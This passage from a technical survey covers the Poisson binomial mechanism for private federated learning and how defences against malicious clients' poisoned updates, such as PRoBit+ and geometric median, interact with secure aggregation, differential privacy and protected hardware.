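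Secure aggregation makes the same kind of coin flip far more useful. *The Poisson binomial mechanism for secure and private federated learning* (Chen, Özgür and Kairouz, 2022) has each client flip a biased coin $m$ times per entry and submit the number of heads. The server sees only the total across clients, so the other clients' flips help to hide each client's own, and each client can use a stronger bias. *SoK* (2026), a survey of cryptographic learning with differential privacy, lists this as the only mechanism in its comparison that does not add noise to gradients.

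With 1,000 clients and vectors of 250 entries, the Poisson binomial mechanism estimated averages about as accurately as standard Gaussian noise at the same privacy level. The tests did not cover model training. Clients sent 11 to 14 bits per entry, depending on $m$, which is only a modest saving over 16-bit gradients. However, stronger privacy requires fewer flips and so shortens the messages, whereas methods that add noise need longer messages for stronger privacy. Youn and colleagues report a better balance of privacy and model accuracy from their random levels, which also work with secure aggregation. *PBM-VFL* (2025) applies the coin-flipping mechanism to vertical federated learning.

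### Defending a total against poisoning

Hiding individual updates rules out Bulyan, trimmed means and any method that keeps an estimate of each client's gradient. Clover also relies on clients to clip their own updates, so a malicious client could submit a very large one without any server detecting it.

Some defences need only totals across clients. SparseFed selects weights from the combined update. Majority vote and robust learning rate use the sum of the clients' signs for each weight, and PRoBit+ uses the number of clients that sent 1. If a share $\beta$ of the clients is malicious, they can shift PRoBit+'s expected estimate for a weight by at most $2\beta b$.

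These limits hold only if every hidden message is valid. Under secure aggregation, a malicious client could submit 1,000 instead of 1 and the mask would hide it. To prevent this, clients would have to prove cryptographically that each value is allowed, much as SparseFed would require proof of an update's norm.

Privacy also makes PRoBit+ easier to attack, because a stricter $\varepsilon$ requires a larger $b$. Suppose honest clients have the value 0.2 and 10% of clients always send −1. The expected estimate is

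$$0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.1\,b,$$

which is 0.08 when $b$ is 1 but −0.82 when $b$ is 10. In the second case, the attackers reverse the update's direction without sending anything that looks unusual. The geometric median, which compares individual updates, did better than PRoBit+ under all four attacks in the CIFAR-10 tests.

Alternatively, clients can add enough noise that the server can safely inspect every message. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) studies how to combine privacy with robustness to malicious clients. But adding noise to each message makes honest clients' messages less alike, which weakens robust aggregation just as compression noise does.

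Protected hardware avoids most of this conflict. A program like OLIVE's could compare individual updates, discard suspicious ones and release only the result, with noise added if necessary. Kato and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage over masking. But the filtering would need the same protection against leaks as the addition, because skipping a rejected client's entries would reveal, through the program's memory accesses, which client was rejected.
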